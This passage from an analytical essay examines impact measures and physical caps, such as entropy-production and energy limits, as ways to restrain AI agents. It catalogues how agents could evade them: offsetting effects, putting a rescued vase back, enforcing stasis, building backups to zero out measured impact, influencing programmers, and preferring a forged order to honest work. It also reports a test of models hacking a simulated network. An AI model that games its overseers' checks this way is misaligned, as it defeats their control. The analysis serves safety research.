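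Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this kind of failure in small simulated worlds. Their measure, which was not physical, penalised an agent for making states harder to reach than they were under the baseline. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent with the starting-state baseline therefore took the sushi off the belt, although it could have reached the goal just as quickly without interfering.

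Comparing the world with what would have happened under the null action solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. In another test, the belt carried a vase that would break when it reached the end, and the agent was rewarded for taking it off. The agent removed the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. The vase would have broken under the null action, so putting it back brought the world closer to the baseline.

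An entropy limit could produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent has to put out a warehouse fire that releases 10 megawatts. Putting it out lowers the region's entropy production by about 34,000 watts per kelvin compared with letting it burn. If the permitted difference is only 341 watts per kelvin, the agent must either leave the fire alone or put it out and then offset the change, by burning about as much fuel somewhere else or by relighting the warehouse after collecting its reward.

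To remedy this, the researchers used a stepwise baseline, in which the agent compares its next action at each step with doing nothing from that point on. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. An agent using this baseline passed both the sushi and the vase tests.

A cap on power measured against a stepwise baseline, though, lets the agent's power use grow slowly without limit. If the agent may add at most 100 kilowatts each minute, it can switch on another 100-kilowatt machine every minute and leave the earlier ones running, since they would keep running if it now did nothing. After a day it would be using 144 megawatts. A penalty on the sum of the changes from every step would count this growth, unlike a cap on each step alone.

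Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested side effects in *SafeLife*, their set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to fixed rules. Patterns in these levels can keep changing after the agent has touched them, or change without the agent touching them at all, so the agent's own effects are hard to separate from other changes. Adding a simple penalty for side effects made some of them worse.

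The designer also has to define the null action, which is what the agent does when it "does nothing". For a new robot, this can mean standing still. For an agent that already runs a power station, sending no commands might shut the station down or let it overheat. If the station would shut down, the rate of entropy production in ordinary operation differs from the rate under the null action by millions of watts per kelvin, and a cap on that difference would forbid the agent from doing its job. The designer could instead define the null action as continuing to run the station as usual, but someone would then have to decide what counts as usual.

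### Fowler's limit and the problem of chaos

Fowler's *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* proposes a limit of δ on the change in entropy production per second, using a regional boundary and a null-action baseline. Fowler expected this limit to rule out almost all unexpected strategies that involve a lot of optimisation, and conjectured that useful tasks need far less entropy than a disaster would. Fowler also suggested that monitoring an agent's entropy production could limit how long it searches for a plan.

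A commenter objected that many impact measures seem reasonable, and that chaos is the main difficulty for any measure based on what would otherwise have happened. In a chaotic system, tiny differences soon grow into large ones. Two versions of the atmosphere that differ by one flap of a butterfly's wings will have entirely different weather after a few weeks.

Arbital's entry explains how this could make an agent permissive. If any action will rearrange the weather anyway, the agent may as well rearrange it to suit its goal. It could cause a hurricane on purpose, and the air molecules would move no further than they would after a butterfly's flap.

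A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem for a limit on the movement of matter. The atmosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. Whatever the agent does, a typical parcel of air could in a few weeks be thousands of kilometres from the average of its possible positions. If that distance is 5,000 kilometres, the air contributes about 2.6 × 10²⁵ kilogram-metres for every action, including the null action. Moving 1.5 billion cars, each weighing 1,400 kilograms, by 1,000 kilometres would add about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ kilogram-metres, which is less than a ten-millionth of the air's contribution. A designer could subtract the air's contribution, but an error of one millionth in that figure would be larger than the contribution from all the cars. Most of the total would also consist of changes that matter to nobody, a general problem with physical measures that Krakovna has pointed out.

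Entropy production is less sensitive, because it can stay nearly the same even when individual molecules end up in different places. But over a small region it still depends on the weather. A cloud that blocks 500 watts of sunlight per square metre over one square kilometre lowers entropy production by about 1.6 million watts per kelvin, nearly 5,000 times the laboratory's contribution. If an agent compared two simulated futures, a cloud that happened to appear in only one of them could make a harmless plan look forbidden.

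Fowler responds to the problem of chaos by saying that a reasonably accurate estimate is enough, which is a good answer for clouds. The agent can average over many possible futures, and if its plan doesn't make clouds more or less likely, they will contribute about the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

The average still has to be accurate to within δ, and the agent has a reason to prefer plans for which it is too low. Suppose the errors for different plans are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 watts per kelvin. Among a million plans, the largest underestimate will be nearly 500 watts per kelvin. With δ set at 341 watts per kelvin, a plan that adds 800 could appear within the limit. If plans with larger effects also earn more reward, the agent will tend to pick plans whose effects it has underestimated.

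Fowler also acknowledged that someone could construct an environment in which the agent's estimate is so wrong that its behaviour becomes arbitrarily bad. Fowler did not count this against the proposal, since people can construct such environments for any safe AI design. That is probably true, but a limit based on an estimate is more vulnerable to this problem than one based on a meter reading.

The commenter suggested learning the "causal backbone" of the world, roughly the main chains of cause and effect along which resources flow, instead of comparing possible futures. Entropy production might help rank those chains by importance. Fowler thought they were both looking for something similar but was unsure that "causal backbone" was the right description. Neither of them turned the idea into a rule an agent could follow.

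Arbital's entry considers counting only the effects an agent can foresee. A lightning strike the agent plans would count, but distant storms its movements happen to cause would not. But the measure would then depend on what the agent knows. Releasing a poison could count as low impact if the agent doesn't know whom it will hurt, so the agent would have a reason not to find out.

### How long to keep counting

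A limit on entropy production per second and a limit on the total over a year can give opposite results. Suppose a reservoir holds a million tonnes of water 100 metres above a valley. The water can release about 980 billion joules as it falls. If it passes through turbines over a year, the average power is about 31 kilowatts, and the region produces about 106 watts per kelvin of entropy once people have used the electricity. If an agent opens the gates and the reservoir empties in an hour, the power is about 270 megawatts and the entropy production is over 900,000 watts per kelvin.

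Fowler's limit would register the flood because it applies to each second. A limit on the year's total might not, because the water would have come down anyway and produced the same entropy while supplying the valley's inhabitants with electricity instead of flooding them.

The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Imagine a self-replicating device that uses 1 watt and doubles in number every week. After four weeks there are 16 devices using 16 watts in total, so a one-month forecast would show nothing alarming. After 17 weeks they use 131 kilowatts and exceed the laboratory's allowance. If they could keep finding energy and materials for a year, they would use about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, more than 200 times as much as humanity does.

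A longer window includes more of the unpredictable future and more of the benefits people wanted from the task. A designer could use several windows, with one limit per second and another per year. The agent could still plan for the damage to begin after the longest window ends. Energy it stores in the meantime, for example in batteries or metal powder, would produce little entropy until then.

### Whether reductions count

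A designer can turn a difference in entropy production into a measure of impact in several ways. Keeping the sign of the difference rewards the agent for reducing entropy production, which gives it a reason to turn off the stars. The designer can avoid this by counting any reduction as zero or, as Fowler does, by using the absolute value. The designer can also divide the region into smaller places, take the absolute difference in each one, and add up the results.

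The table applies these rules to the laboratory and to a power station that turns 3 gigawatts of fuel into heat and electricity. In the last row, the agent shuts the station down and burns the same amount of fuel in a field elsewhere in the region. For simplicity, all the station's entropy production counts as happening at the station.

| Action | Signed difference | Increases only | Absolute difference | Absolute differences summed by place |
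|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the laboratory | 341 | 341 | 341 | 341 |
| Shut down the power station | −10.2 million | 0 | 10.2 million | 10.2 million |
| Shut it down and burn the fuel in a field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.5 million |

*All figures are in watts per kelvin.*

Counting only increases lets the agent save energy without penalty, for example by insulating a building, but it also ignores every harm done by stopping something. A calculation for the whole Earth shows that this omission is serious.

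The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night and over its whole surface of 510 trillion square metres. This comes to P ≈ 1.22 × 10¹⁷ watts. The light comes from the Sun's surface at about 5,772 kelvin, and the Earth radiates the same power back into space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. Treating both as ordinary flows of heat, the entropy production is

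σ = P(1/255 − 1/5,772) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin

The roughly 8.3 billion people alive give off about 100 watts each, or 830 billion watts altogether. Dividing by 293 kelvin gives about 2.8 billion watts per kelvin, which is about 6 millionths of the Earth's total. (Radiation carries more entropy than this simple formula allows for, and including it lowers the share to about 5 millionths.)

If everyone died, human metabolism would stop contributing to the Earth's entropy production. A measure that counts only increases would not include this decrease.

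The loss would count under an absolute limit, and at 2.8 billion watts per kelvin it is millions of times the laboratory's allowance. But nobody could detect it by measuring the planet's total, because the Sun's output varies by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle, which changes the total by more than 150 times as much as the loss does. Comparing two predictions works better because the Sun's output would be the same in both.

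Even a perfect prediction might show a smaller change than 2.8 billion watts per kelvin. If people no longer ate their food, animals and microbes would eat much of it and give off similar heat. Human industry contributes more to the total because it uses about 23 times as much power as human bodies do, but an agent could keep power stations and furnaces running with nobody left to use them. It could also replace each person's metabolism with a 100-watt heater.

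Arbital's entry describes the same kind of offsetting with death rates. An agent cures cancer with as little impact as possible and then kills enough people to keep the number of deaths at its previous level. If impact is measured by entropy production instead, the agent can use any source of heat as an offset and doesn't have to replace the deaths it prevented.

Adding up the absolute differences by place makes many offsets visible, as the last row of the table shows, but an agent can still divert energy within one place. Suppose the agent covers a square kilometre of desert with solar panels that absorb as much sunlight as the sand did, an average of 250 megawatts. At 20% efficiency, the panels supply 50 megawatts, enough for 500 laboratories. If the agent uses the electricity on the same square kilometre, almost all of it becomes heat there, and entropy production hardly changes.

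The Earth absorbs about 6,400 times as much power from the Sun as humanity uses. An agent could in principle use much of that power to rearrange the planet's surface while staying within a tight limit on changes in entropy production. This is the strongest reason to think the reply to akeshet was right about offsets. A limit on the energy the agent's machines draw would count the 50 megawatts, provided the accounting boundary included the panels.

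### Enforced stasis

An agent can also keep its measured impact low by keeping the rest of the world close to how it would have been if the agent had performed the null action. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done in that case. In another, it spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state it would otherwise have been in.

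Whether a physical limit encourages this depends on how designers enforce it. If they penalize every joule of difference, the agent has a reason to correct even small ones. A cap with some slack is safer. Surprised programmers who work late with the lights on might add a few hundred watts, which the agent can ignore if its limit is 100 kilowatts.

The incentive gets stronger if designers compare the agent's prediction for the null action with a measurement taken afterwards, which they might prefer because it doesn't rely on the agent's forecast of its own effects. An unexpected cloud then counts against the agent, so the agent would benefit from controlling the clouds. Fowler's rule avoids this by comparing two predictions.

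Planning across several tasks creates a further problem. In Arbital's example, the agent uses its first task to quietly build a weather-control system, so that its actions during the second task will no longer disturb the weather. It might also influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks. To prevent this, a designer could have the agent consider each task separately, but the agent would then also ignore any problems it is creating for later tasks.

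### Two agents that each count as harmless

Stuart Armstrong noticed that a null-action baseline can fail when there are two agents, as Arbital's entry recounts. Suppose two robots have to dig a canal that takes 10 gigajoules of fuel. Each normally does half the work, but if one stops, the other will do all of it. Robot A calculates that the region will use 10 gigajoules whether or not A digs, so its impact is zero. Robot B gets the same answer. No cap on impact, however low, would stop either robot, even though together they use 10 gigajoules.

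A single agent could arrange this for itself in one round by building a backup that will finish any task the agent abandons. From the next round onwards, the agent and the backup both count as having no impact.

Philosophers call a closely related problem preemption. Suzy throws a rock that breaks a bottle, and Billy's rock arrives a moment later. The bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown, but her rock clearly broke it. This is a standard problem for the view that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. A null-action baseline applies the same test.

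One fix is to compare the world with what would happen if both robots did nothing. The pair then has an impact of 10 gigajoules. A designer could divide this between them using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join the group. Whichever robot joins first adds 10 gigajoules and the other adds none, so each robot's average is 5 gigajoules.

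This works only if the designer knows who belongs to the group. The backup might be a rival company's agent or a human crew that would have dug the canal by hand. If the group includes everyone who might have stepped in, the null action means that many people do nothing, and the resulting world is even harder to predict.

Fuel meters on the robots don't have this problem. Each one would show 5 gigajoules, regardless of what the other robot was prepared to do. But a designer who relies on meters can't count the fires, floods and misdirected trains that an agent causes outside its own machines.

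## Setting a limit that allows useful work and stops disasters

After choosing a quantity and deciding which changes to count against the agent, a designer still has to set the limit. Fowler conjectured that the entropy production "budget" an agent needs for economically useful tasks is well below what it would need to cause an existential disaster, meaning one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's future.

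### What the conjecture requires

Let b(x) be the smallest entropy production with which an agent could bring about x. The requirement that a cap B lie above every useful task and below every disaster then becomes

max b(useful task) < B < min b(disaster)

How much entropy a typical disaster produces doesn't matter, because a single cheap one is enough to close the gap.

Many disasters involve enormous physical changes. Warming the atmosphere by 10 degrees takes about 5 × 10²² joules, since it has a mass of 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms and each kilogram takes about 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. That is more than 80 years of humanity's energy use, and nearly 200 billion times what the 100-kilowatt laboratory uses in a month. If an agent had to supply this energy itself, any limit suited to a laboratory would stop it.

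Useful tasks can also produce a lot of entropy. A 3-gigawatt power station produces it at about 10 million watts per kelvin, so a single limit that allowed every useful task would have to be at least that high. Designers could instead set a separate limit for each task, with 341 watts per kelvin for the laboratory and far more for the power station. The laboratory's limit would then be much tighter, but a disaster could still produce as little entropy as before.

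### A network attack for $168

A recent test gives an idea of how much energy a cyberattack takes. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

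The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other differences from a real attack. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding. A configuration error gave the models more initial internal access than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate. But the institute had not planted a way in, and the models had no internet access.

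If all $168 had been spent on electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, it would have paid for 1,680 kilowatt-hours, or about 6 gigajoules, roughly an eighth of the electricity needed to smelt a tonne of aluminium. The true figure is probably much lower, because the price of using a model also covers chips, buildings and staff. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a server with two AI chips that drew an average of 1,406 watts while a fairly small model worked as a coding agent. The attack would have had to keep 78 of those servers busy to use 6 gigajoules in 15.4 hours.

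Six gigajoules spread over 15.4 hours is 109 kilowatts, or about 372 watts per kelvin of entropy production. That would slightly exceed the laboratory's allowance of 341 watts per kelvin, but the agent could comply by working a little more slowly. Breaking into the network would add little else to the region's total, since a computer draws about the same power whoever controls it.

The test suggests that an agent could seriously harm a company with less energy than a smelter uses to produce one tonne of metal. It doesn't refute Fowler's conjecture, because a break-in at one company is not an existential disaster.

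### How much energy an AI query takes

Most AI queries use far less. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) estimates that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) in May 2025. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, collects similar figures for ChatGPT, including 0.34 watt-hours from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 0.3 from the research group Epoch AI.

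Longer tasks take much more energy. Luo and colleagues measured the energy their whole server used on school-level competition problems and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix. The table compares their results with the other figures. The last column shows how many times each task could be run on the 260 gigajoules the laboratory uses in a month.

| Task | Energy | Number per 260 gigajoules |
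|---|---|---|
| Answer a median Gemini prompt | 864 joules | 300 million |
| Solve a MATH-500 problem | 53,600 joules | 4.9 million |
| Solve a harder AIME problem | 313,000 joules | 830,000 |
| Fix a software bug | 2.99 million joules | 87,000 |
| Compromise the simulated network | up to about 6 billion joules | at least 43 |

An agent that had the laboratory's whole budget for computing could therefore do a great deal of work, harmful or otherwise, without exceeding it.

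The figures also depend on which energy uses are counted. Google's 0.24 watt-hours includes idle machines, cooling and other data-centre overheads, while a narrower method gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt. Luo and colleagues found that readings from the AI chips alone missed 41% to 45% of their server's energy use.

They also found that an answer takes less energy when the server is busy, because a server can work on several requests at once (called batching) with only a slight rise in power. When the arrival rate went from 1 request per second to 16, the energy per token (a chunk of text a few characters long) fell from 2.96 joules to 0.92. The coding agent, which worked alone and often waited for other programs to finish, used 58 joules per token. So under a cap in joules, how much thinking an agent could do would depend on how many other people were using the same server.

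Agents also use more energy because they reread long records of their earlier work. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a typical agent's request takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, or 4.8 times as much if the results of earlier reading are stored.

### When a penalty favours forgery

A limit can also change which plan an agent prefers. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to stop a factory from polluting a river. Success is worth 100 points, and the agent has three options. It can install a filter, which takes 50 gigajoules and is certain to work. It can send the regulator an honest report, which has a 60% chance of working. Or it can forge an order from the regulator to the factory, which has a 90% chance. Both messages use negligible energy because the agent only sends a signal and other people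 do the work. The penalty is 1 point per gigajoule.

| Plan | Energy (gigajoules) | Expected score without a penalty | With the penalty | With a 10-gigajoule cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the filter | 50 | 100 | 50 | forbidden |
| Send an honest report | almost 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Forge an order | almost 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The penalty makes the agent forge the order instead of installing the filter, and even the honest report scores higher than the filter. The cap has the same effect because it rules out the filter but allows both messages.

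A smaller penalty would help here. The filter scores 100 − 50λ, so it beats the forged order as long as λ is below 0.2 points per gigajoule. But a smaller penalty works only because the filter is the best plan when there is no penalty. If the forged order were certain to work and the filter had a 90% chance of working, no penalty on energy would make the agent choose the filter.

Raising the penalty doesn't make the agent honest either. If each message takes 1,000 joules, or a millionth of a gigajoule, the honest report's score falls to zero at a penalty of 60 million points per gigajoule, and the forged order's score falls to zero at 90 million. Between those two penalties, the forged order is the only plan that scores higher than doing nothing.

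Any cap high enough to permit the filter, at least 50 gigajoules, also permits the forged order. The inequality for B cannot hold in this example because the useful plan uses more energy than the harmful one.

The result also depends on the accounting boundary. Suppose either message, if it works, leads the factory to install the same filter, and the designer counts those 50 gigajoules as the agent's. The expected energy is then 30 gigajoules for the report and 45 for the forged order, and the penalty reduces their scores to 30 and 45. The filter plan again scores highest, at 50. However, the 10-gigajoule cap, if applied to expected energy, would now forbid all three plans.

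### Capping the agent's own computing

Sending a forged order takes almost no energy, but the agent has to think of it first. A designer could therefore limit the energy available for thinking by capping the power of the computers that run the agent.

Luo and colleagues tested power caps on their two chips to save energy rather than to restrain the model. When the model worked on reasoning problems, caps of 500 and 600 watts per chip had no effect because each chip drew only about 420. A cap of 400 watts lowered the power without slowing the model. At 300 watts, the model's speed fell to about a third, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy as at 400. Lowering a power cap can thus have no effect down to some threshold and a large effect just below it, and can also increase the total energy a task takes.

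A cap on energy per problem might reduce the agent's ability by less than its designer expects. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues report that a model's accuracy rises as it reasons for longer, but its energy use rises faster. Accuracy per joule was highest at a moderate amount of reasoning. An agent with a fixed energy budget could therefore get more correct answers by reasoning for a moderate time about each problem.

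These results are for particular chips and models. Fowler proposed a bound on an agent's search, derived from the agent's entropy production, that was meant to hold for any technology.

### Landauer's limit and the bound on search

The physical basis for this kind of bound is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, which follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

1. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
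2. Erasing the cell means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Its entropy is then zero, so it has fallen by k ln 2.
3. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

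Suppose that each step of a search erases m bits, because the computer clears its working memory to make room for the next candidate plan. When the computer has filled and cleared its memory, it is back where it started, and the heat it released is a net increase in entropy. If it produces entropy at a rate σ for a time t, the number of steps n satisfies

n ≤ σt / (m k ln 2)

Temperature does not appear in this formula. A colder computer releases less heat per erased bit, but the entropy is the same.

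For a 100-kilowatt computer at 300 kelvin, σ is 333 watts per kelvin, which allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ erased bits per second. If checking one plan erases a million bits, the computer can check at most 9 × 10²⁵ plans in a month.

That limit is extremely loose. Fowler acknowledged that it is many orders of magnitude above what today's computers can do. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?*, an article on research by Alec Litowitz, Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov, quantifies the gap. The researchers count a token as 12 bits, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per token, and estimate that current chips use about 50 quintillion (5 × 10¹⁹) times as much.

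This comparison probably exaggerates how far ordinary chips could improve, because the 12 bits cover only the finished token, not the calculation that produced it. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size that Luo and colleagues used, performs roughly 54 billion arithmetic operations per token. If each operation erases 16 bits, the minimum energy per token is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules. Their server used 0.92 joules per token at its most efficient, about 370 million times as much. With 100 kilowatts, servers like theirs could produce around 109,000 tokens per second, while hardware at Landauer's limit could produce 40 trillion.

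A power cap restricts an agent running on today's chips mainly because those chips are inefficient. For a guarantee that holds for any ordinary chip, a designer has to assume that the agent can compute hundreds of millions of times faster than today's chips allow on the same power.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of how good the resulting plan is. Finding a name in an unsorted list of a million can take a million comparisons, but in an alphabetical list it takes about 20. An agent may begin with the results of earlier searches, such as those its developers ran during training. A meter on the finished agent wouldn't register the energy used in training, though some laws set thresholds for the computing used there.

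### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer could in principle calculate while erasing hardly any. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has discarded information. A reversible gate keeps enough output to recover the inputs.

A computer built from reversible gates could search for a plan, copy the best one into a separate memory, and then run the calculation backwards. This would return its working memory to the original state without erasing any bits. If the copied plan is a million bits long, erasing it releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat, whether the search covered a thousand plans or 10²⁵.

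In the formula above, m would then be close to zero and there would be almost no limit on n. The bound holds only for machines that erase at least some fixed number of bits at every step, although Fowler described it as apparently independent of the computer's design.

A reversible computer needs extra memory for results that an ordinary one would discard, and extra time to run backwards. Its heat output approaches the minimum only as it runs more slowly. Quantum computers also calculate in reversible steps, but resetting their memory still releases heat. Today's AI chips are not reversible, so reversible computing is a problem only for a limit that must also work on future hardware.

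### Watts per unit of intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, relates a system's power to its ability. Perrier measures intelligence, I, by giving the system a score between 0 and 1 on each task in a set, weighting the scores by difficulty and adding them up. The paper's main inequality can take this form:

I ≤ αPτ / (cF)

P is the system's power, τ is how long it runs, and c is Landauer's limit for one bit. F is the energy the hardware uses divided by the minimum energy the calculation needs. The last term, α, is the most intelligence the system can get from one irreversible operation, such as erasing a bit.

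If a designer knew α and F, capping the power would also cap the intelligence. By the same inequality, the cap would weaken if better hardware lowered F or better algorithms raised α, because the agent could then do more with the same power. F can't go below 1, but Perrier gives no maximum for α.

Perrier's bound still applies when the hardware is as close to reversible as possible, because Perrier assumes that intelligence requires irreversible operations. Perrier argues that planning means comparing possible futures and then merging or overwriting them in memory, which discards information. People normally write planning programs this way, but the argument doesn't show that they have to, since a reversible computer could keep the rejected futures until it ran the calculation backwards. Perrier notes that research on the thermodynamics of intelligence is at an early stage and that it is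 unclear how widely the approach applies.

Even a correct bound on intelligence would restrict useful and harmful thinking equally, because the same α, P and F apply whether the agent is designing a filter or forging an order.

### How fixed caps wear out

A fixed energy cap becomes less restrictive as tasks take less energy. In the AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429, compared with $168 for its successor. If we again assume that all the money bought electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the median run used about 15 gigajoules with the older model and 6 with the newer one. A 10-gigajoule cap would then have stopped the older model's median run and allowed the newer one's.

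According to Chicago Booth, the price of a million tokens fell a thousandfold, from $60 in late 2021 to 6 cents in late 2024. Energy use per token may not have fallen as much, because prices can also fall for other reasons, such as competition. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that models anyone can download had caught up with the leading models of four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. People can run such models on their own computers, where a cap applies only if they choose to install one.

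If the energy for a task falls by a factor r each year, a task that needs E today will fit under a cap B after

t = log(E/B) / log r

years. Suppose a harmful plan now takes 10,000 gigajoules of computing and the cap is 10. If its energy falls tenfold each year, as token prices did, the cap stops the plan for three years. If the energy only halves each year, the cap lasts about ten.

Designers could lower the cap each year as efficiency improves. This might work for a while for an agent that only computes, since its useful tasks would also need less energy. But designers would have to predict the improvements, including any the agent makes to its own software.

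An agent that also runs physical equipment is a harder case, because better software can't reduce the energy that chemistry requires. The smelter uses about 65 gigajoules to make each tonne of aluminium, and at least 29 of those have to end up in the metal. A cap that allows one tonne also allows about 11 network attacks at 6 gigajoules each. If the energy per attack fell tenfold each year, the same cap would allow about 11,000 attacks after three years. The designer could never lower the cap below 29 gigajoules without stopping the smelter.

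## Why a message can do great harm with little energy

The forged order to the factory is a trigger, an act that releases energy stored somewhere else. The size of the effect depends on what receives the trigger, so metering the agent's own power supply gives very little information about it.

### Energy gain

Energy gain is the energy an act releases divided by the energy the act itself supplies:

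G = E_released / E_supplied

Suppose a pistol's trigger takes a steady force of 25 newtons and moves 10 millimetres. The shooter's finger supplies 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 joules. The cartridge holds 0.4 grams of powder, which releases about 4,000 joules per gram, or 1,600 joules in total. The energy gain is 1,600 ÷ 0.25 = 6,400. An 8-gram bullet that leaves the barrel at 350 metres per second carries 490 of those joules, and most of the rest becomes heat.

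The energy released by a gunshot depends on the cartridge, not on how hard the trigger is pulled. Pulling twice as hard does not make the bullet any faster, and the same pull with an empty chamber releases no powder energy.

The table applies the formula to four other acts. The assumed values are 0.03 joules for a light push on a switch, 1,000 joules for the heat from a burning match, and 20 tonnes of dry wood burned on each of 1,000 hectares for the forest fire. The missile carries a 100-kiloton warhead, and the order to launch it uses as much energy as the email that used the most in the earlier comparison.

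| Act | Energy supplied (joules) | Energy released (joules) | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a pistol's trigger | 0.25 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Switch on a kettle | 0.03 | 360,000 | 12 million |
| Open the valve of a full reservoir | 60,000 | 980 billion | 16 million |
| Drop a match in a dry forest | 1,000 | 360 trillion | 360 billion |
| Order a missile launch by email | 1,020 | 420 trillion | 410 billion |

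Capping the energy gain would not reliably separate harmful actions from harmless ones, because switching on a kettle has nearly the same gain as flooding a valley and a far higher gain than firing a pistol. Modern machines have switches so that people can start them with very little effort.

The match lights the forest by heating it, so a cooler match might fail, but the email's effect depends on what it says. If the sender changes one digit of the target's coordinates, the missile destroys a different city, although the email takes the same energy to send. Sending such an email is an information action, an act whose effects depend on the content of a signal and hardly at all on its energy. Many information actions release stored energy, but some, such as a fraudulent bank transfer, cause harm without releasing any.

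### Mayer and Maxwell on release

Physicists noticed the problem soon after they worked out that energy is conserved. The encyclopedia entry *Mayer, Julius Robert* describes Robert Mayer, a German physician, as an early formulator of that principle. In the 1840s Mayer argued that a cause equals its effect, meaning that energy that disappears in one form must reappear in the same amount in another.

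A trigger can release much more energy than it supplies without violating conservation of energy. In an 1876 essay on *Auslösung*, the German word for release, Mayer discussed processes that start only when something sets them off, such as the explosion of hydrogen and oxygen after a spark. The explosion's energy was already in the gases. Mayer concluded that nobody could treat releases mathematically the way physicists treat energy.

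James Clerk Maxwell had already given a more general account in his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873). He called a system unstable if an infinitely small change in its present state can make a finite difference to its state a finite time later. Such a system holds potential energy that cannot turn into motion until the system reaches a certain configuration. Reaching it takes some work, but the amount "bears no definite proportion to the energy developed".

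Maxwell called these configurations singular points. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, a spore that blights a potato crop and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Maxwell thought that more complex beings have more singular points, and that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of them. If he is even roughly right, a designer can't solve the problem by banning an agent from using triggers, because the ban would also rule out most useful work.

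Maxwell's essay was about free will, and he was interested in prediction. Near a singular point, approximate knowledge is not enough to predict what will happen. Maxwell added that such points are isolated and occupy very little of a person's life, which is why people of settled character are often predictable. An agent's forecasts could likewise be usually right but wrong on the few occasions that matter most.

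Maxwell also mentioned guncotton, an explosive that sometimes went off by itself. Chemists were mainly looking for a kind that stayed inert despite small irregularities in how people made and stored it, not trying to predict when it would explode. They were working on the explosive rather than on what set it off.

### Does a cause have to pass on energy?

A designer who limits the energy an agent supplies adopts, perhaps without noticing, a disputed view of what causation is. The philosopher David Fair proposed in 1979 that a cause is connected to its effect by a flow of energy or momentum. Phil Dowe later developed the conserved quantity theory, which says that two objects interact causally when they exchange any quantity that physics treats as conserved, including electric charge.

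The theory is attractive partly because it separates real processes from apparent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* contrasts billiard balls rolling across a table with moving shadows and spots of light. A rolling ball carries its energy with it. When a spot of light moves across a wall, the light at each position comes from the lamp, not from the previous position.

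The theory also correctly implies that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, because only Suzy's rock passed energy to it. Fuel meters on the two canal-digging robots work for the same reason.

Triggers are much harder to explain for the theory that causes must pass on energy. Jonathan Schaffer, another philosopher, pointed out that in many guns the trigger is connected to a catch that holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the catch and releases the spring, which drives the hammer into the cartridge. The finger's energy goes into moving the catch, and none of it has to reach the hammer or the bullet, so the theory implies that pulling the trigger did not cause the shot.

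Schaffer called this causation by disconnection, because the cause removes a barrier and passes nothing on to the effect. It is very common. A failing heart kills by cutting off the brain's oxygen. A muscle contracts after a nerve signal leads to the removal of a protein that was blocking its moving parts, so even Suzy's throw depended on disconnections inside her arm.

One of several replies from defenders of the theory is that the finger did not cause the shot in the strict sense. Energy flows unbroken from the spring to the bullet, and the finger only stopped the catch from blocking that flow. Dowe treats preventions and omissions as a separate relation, similar enough to causation that people use the same word for both.

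*The Conserved Quantity Theory Defended* (2000) argues that the theory is mainly an empirical analysis of causation, not a conceptual one. The theory is meant to describe what causation turns out to be in the actual world, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. If so, a mismatch with the way people talk about guns is not decisive evidence against the theory.

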